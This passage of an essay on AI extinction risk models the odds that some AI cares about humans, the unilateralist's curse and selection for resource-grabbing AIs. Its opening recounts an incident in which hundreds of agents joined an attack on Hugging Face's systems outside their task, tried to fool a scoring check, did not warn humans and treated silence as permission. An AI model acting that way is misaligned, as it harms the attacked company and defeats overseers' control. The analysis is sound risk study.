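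Some of the 1,200 agents had stopped running before the attack began, so the 700 that joined were a larger proportion of those able to take part. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

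About 95% of the 1,200 agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents therefore amount to about two samples of the values an AI could have, both from the same company.

A few agents did object. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website explaining the episode to a general audience, counts at least twenty that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three that considered warning humans. METR found no evidence that any of them gave a warning. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which had itself found a way into Hugging Face's systems, vetoed a plan to deceive people. These objections limited what a few agents did but didn't end the attack, which wound down after something outside the agents' control apparently stopped many of their runs. Hugging Face later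 locked out the rest.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning somebody, the chance that none would was about one in 170,000. Either the chance per agent was far below 1%, or the copies tended to make the same choice. This inference is less certain because the agents may have had no easy way to reach a human. Wijk and colleagues could also have missed a warning, since they had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of it.

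The agents also shared a mistake. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they soon worked out how to produce the required answers anyway. But they believed that the scoring system would check how they got the answers. They spent days on ways to fool this check, and hoped that Hugging Face's data would show how it worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never included such a check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers. One simple test might have exposed the error, but the agents did not correct it, even though there were over a thousand of them and they shared a message board.

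They were, however, very good at helping one another. Some risked their own chance of success to get information for the rest, which is more than theory predicts for players in a volunteer's dilemma. Although several of them had little left to lose and others pressed them hard, the group still got its volunteers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to work with other agents might explain some of the cooperation. A group of similar caring AIs could perhaps overcome free riding in the same way, but similar uncaring AIs could also cooperate against outsiders, as this group did.

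None of these agents was deciding whether humans lived, and the artificial setting rewarded hacking. The incident is better evidence about how copies of a model act together than about whether future AIs will care.

### Whether adding AIs helps

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states that building a thousand AIs makes no difference if they all care about slightly different strange things. When $p$ is tiny, the best-shot formula is close to $np$. With $p$ at one in a million, a thousand independent AIs would give humans a 0.1% chance that at least one cares, so each AI helps a little but the total is still negligible. Raising the chance to 50% would take about 693,000 independent AIs.

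If $p$ is 1%, the chance that the same thousand AIs include at least one that cares is 99.996%. The dispute over adding AIs is therefore mostly about $p$. If $p$ is as tiny as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the rest of their claim follows.

Nobody knows $p$, and this uncertainty makes the AIs' chances of caring depend on one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that today's training methods give every AI a 20% chance of caring, and a 50% chance that they give every AI none. Each AI then has a 10% chance on average. But the chance that at least one of ten AIs cares is 45%, rather than the 65% it would be if their chances were independent, and adding more AIs cannot raise it above 50%. Someone who is 90% sure that the methods never produce caring AIs should not put the chance above 10%, even for a million AIs.

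Paul Christiano has applied the same reasoning to the preferences within one mind. In his comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he argued that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely that at least a trillionth of them are kind, because less correlated preferences give more chances for kindness. This is the best-shot formula with preferences in place of AIs, and it has the same limit, since having more preferences doesn't help if they all come from a training process that never produces kindness.

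Even if $p$ is fairly high, an extra AI may be dangerous. A commenter in an online discussion of this question accepted that, all else being equal, more AIs would help if their chances of caring were somewhat independent and non-negligible, but thought that adding AIs would also cause problems. Besides the "one bad apple" danger described earlier, a larger group might find it harder to agree to stop anyone from building new, worse AIs, and a rush to release more AIs would leave less time to make the first ones care.

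A small extension of the formulas combines the two effects. Let $q$ be the chance that an uncaring AI is lethal, meaning that it has the motive and the means to kill humans and nobody stops it or pays it to hold back. Suppose humans survive if at least one AI cares and none is lethal. With independent draws,

$$P = \bigl[1-(1-p)\,q\bigr]^n - \bigl[(1-p)(1-q)\bigr]^n$$

The first term is the chance that no AI is lethal. The second removes the cases in which no AI is lethal but none cares either. With $p$ at 10% and $q$ at 5%, the results are:

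| Number of AIs | At least one cares | None is lethal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 96% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 63% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 40% | 35% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 1% | 1% |

Humans are most likely to survive here with eleven AIs. Up to that number, the possible benefit of adding an AI that cares outweighs the possible harm of adding one that is lethal, and after that the harm is greater. If $p$ is 0.1% instead, the best number is about twenty, but humans still survive less than 1% of the time.

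The exact numbers mean little, because the calculation treats $q$ as fixed. If more AIs share the same total power, each has less of it, and fewer may be able to do lethal damage alone. That would lower $q$ for waste heat but barely change it for an engineered pandemic.

### When caring AIs make mistakes

So far we have assumed that a caring AI does no harm. But well-meaning agents can cause harm through a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It arises when several agents can each take some action alone, and each has to judge whether the action would do good. If the action is harmful, most of them may see that, but the one with the most favourable opinion of it goes ahead anyway. The outcome depends only on the highest estimate, just as a best-shot good depends only on the highest contribution.

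Suppose that ten caring AIs each consider a surprise attack on an uncaring one. In fact the attack would start a war that ruined the farmland, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would save humans. The chance that at least one attacks is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With a hundred caring AIs, the chance of helpful action is over 99%. Having more caring AIs makes helpful action more likely, but also raises the chance that some will cause harm while trying to help.

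Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that agents in this position should give some weight to what the others think. Requiring at least three of the ten to approve would cut the chance of the mistaken attack from 40% to about 1%. Requiring all ten to approve would almost eliminate it, but would block many actions that humans need. If an attack would save humans and each AI has an 80% chance of seeing this, all ten agree only 11% of the time, while at least three agree almost always.

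If all ten AIs make the same errors, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to 5%, because they are in effect making a single judgement. But a vote can no longer catch a mistake, because all ten make it.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked out rules for holding and vetoing one another's actions, with mixed results. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that hesitated to replace a missing shared file that another agent was responsible for. It looked at what others had done in similar cases, announced a countdown, waited, and went ahead when no one objected. The agent responsible for the file later thanked it. A different agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. When none answered in time, it took their silence as permission.

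### Risks that repeat every year

An agreement that holds this year may fail in the next. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving a century is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, humans have about a 37% chance of surviving a century. This is also the chance that a hundred AIs all hold back once if each is 99% reliable. The chances multiply in both cases, because humans have to survive every year and every AI has to hold back. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival falls to about one in 23,000. For a 90% chance of surviving a century, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.1%.

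Over time, having more caring AIs makes it more likely that at least one remains to protect humans, but having more dangerous AIs makes it more likely that one does something lethal. Suppose that each caring AI has an independent 1% chance every year of being destroyed or ceasing to care, and that nothing replaces it. One caring AI then has a 37% chance of lasting a century. The chance that at least one lasts is 75% with three and 99% with ten. If ten dangerous AIs each have an independent 1% chance every year of doing something lethal, the chance that none does so in a century is one in 23,000.

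Humans can survive indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the chance of never suffering a fatal failure is 82%. The risk could fall this way if defences improved or the AIs' agreements became harder to break, but it could also rise.

### Selection for expansion

One reason to expect it to rise is that the mix of AIs may change. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Arnold (2025) makes assumptions he considers very optimistic, namely that the first powerful AIs are somewhat nice, humans keep some control over them, defensive technology stops most dangerous outbreaks, and the Earth begins as a protected zone. But in his scenario nobody has fully solved the problem of giving AIs the right values, and no single authority is in charge. He guesses that most biological humans would still die within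 10 to 80 years, or else die out, become uploads without clearly agreeing to it, or change into something much less human. He thinks 80 years is unrealistically long and stresses that he is very uncertain about the whole argument.

Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so AIs will have descendants that differ from them. Some lines of descent will want to take as many resources as they can, and Arnold adds, "It only takes one." This behavior may be tolerable while the solar system still has untapped resources. Once those run out, the lines that took the most will have the most power, and their descendants will inherit the tendency to take more. Arnold, who credits the economist Robin Hanson with arguments of this kind, expects all of this to happen hundreds or thousands of times faster than human history.

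Selection could shift wealth toward less restrained AIs even if no AI changes its mind. In a simple example, ten AIs start with equal wealth. Nine are restrained and their wealth stays constant, while the tenth is less restrained and doubles its wealth every year. The tenth owns 78% of the total after five years and 99% after ten, though the other nine are as restrained as they were at the start.

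Arnold illustrates the temptation with a video game in which he had to build a rocket on an inhabited planet. He tried to spare the native creatures, but found it harder and harder not to take land and oil that they could barely defend. He acknowledges that a game proves little, so he also cites empires that took land from weaker peoples. He thinks an AI might have an advantage because it could modify itself to stop feeling the temptation. But its descendants would have to keep that modification.

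In the comment on kindness quoted above, which predates Arnold's essay, Christiano called the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness close to trivial. He thought that whether AIs are slightly kind depends mostly on quirks of how their minds form, and that appeals to selection can't settle it. Some arithmetic, not his, supports the point about selection. Growing from today's energy use to the whole output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings, and going from one star to $10^{20}$ stars takes about 66 more. Suppose a caring line devotes a fixed share of its growth to humans during all 110 doublings, while an uncaring rival devotes none.

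| Share of growth spent on humans | Final size compared with the rival |
|---|---|
| A billionth | Smaller by 1 part in 13 million |
| 1% | 47% |
| 10% | 0.05% |

Selection would barely affect a line of AIs that gave a billionth, but would nearly wipe out one that gave a tenth. Similarly, Christiano concedes that he expects an AI to stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious handicap. Pausing for humans during an industrial race, as in the growth model above, would be such a handicap.

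Slight kindness could also disappear by accident. If each doubling carried a 1% chance that a careless modification would remove a line's concern for humans, only about a third of the lines would still have it after 110 doublings. An AI that could check its descendants' values before releasing them might keep this chance much lower.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of survival. Christiano's is about whether caring AIs would go on caring. If they did, humans could count on some AI to feed them. Arnold's "one" is a line of AIs that never cared, and the kindness of other AIs does not make it hold back from harming humans. Supply could therefore remain secure for as long as there were humans to feed, even if abstention failed.

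Arnold thinks superintelligent AIs could probably see this coming and agree on a permanent safeguard. They would have to agree while AIs that care about something besides growth are still strong enough to enforce the agreement. Even a one-year delay might be too long, because AIs could be fast enough to fit hundreds or thousands of years of change into it. If the yearly chance of such an agreement is 5% and the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, the agreement comes first 83% of the time. If both chances are 1%, it comes first half the time.

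Arnold recalls Hanson objecting that anything able to police every mind forever would need an absurd amount of power and might prevent all kinds of valuable change. Arnold agrees, and says this is why the problem is hard. For humans, it also matters whose values the safeguard would enforce. Suppose ten AIs each have an independent 10% chance of caring about humans. If they handed all power to one of the ten at random, the chance that it cared would be 10%. If they instead agreed to give each member's aims some weight, one caring member could be enough to have humans included, and the chance that there is at least one is 65%.
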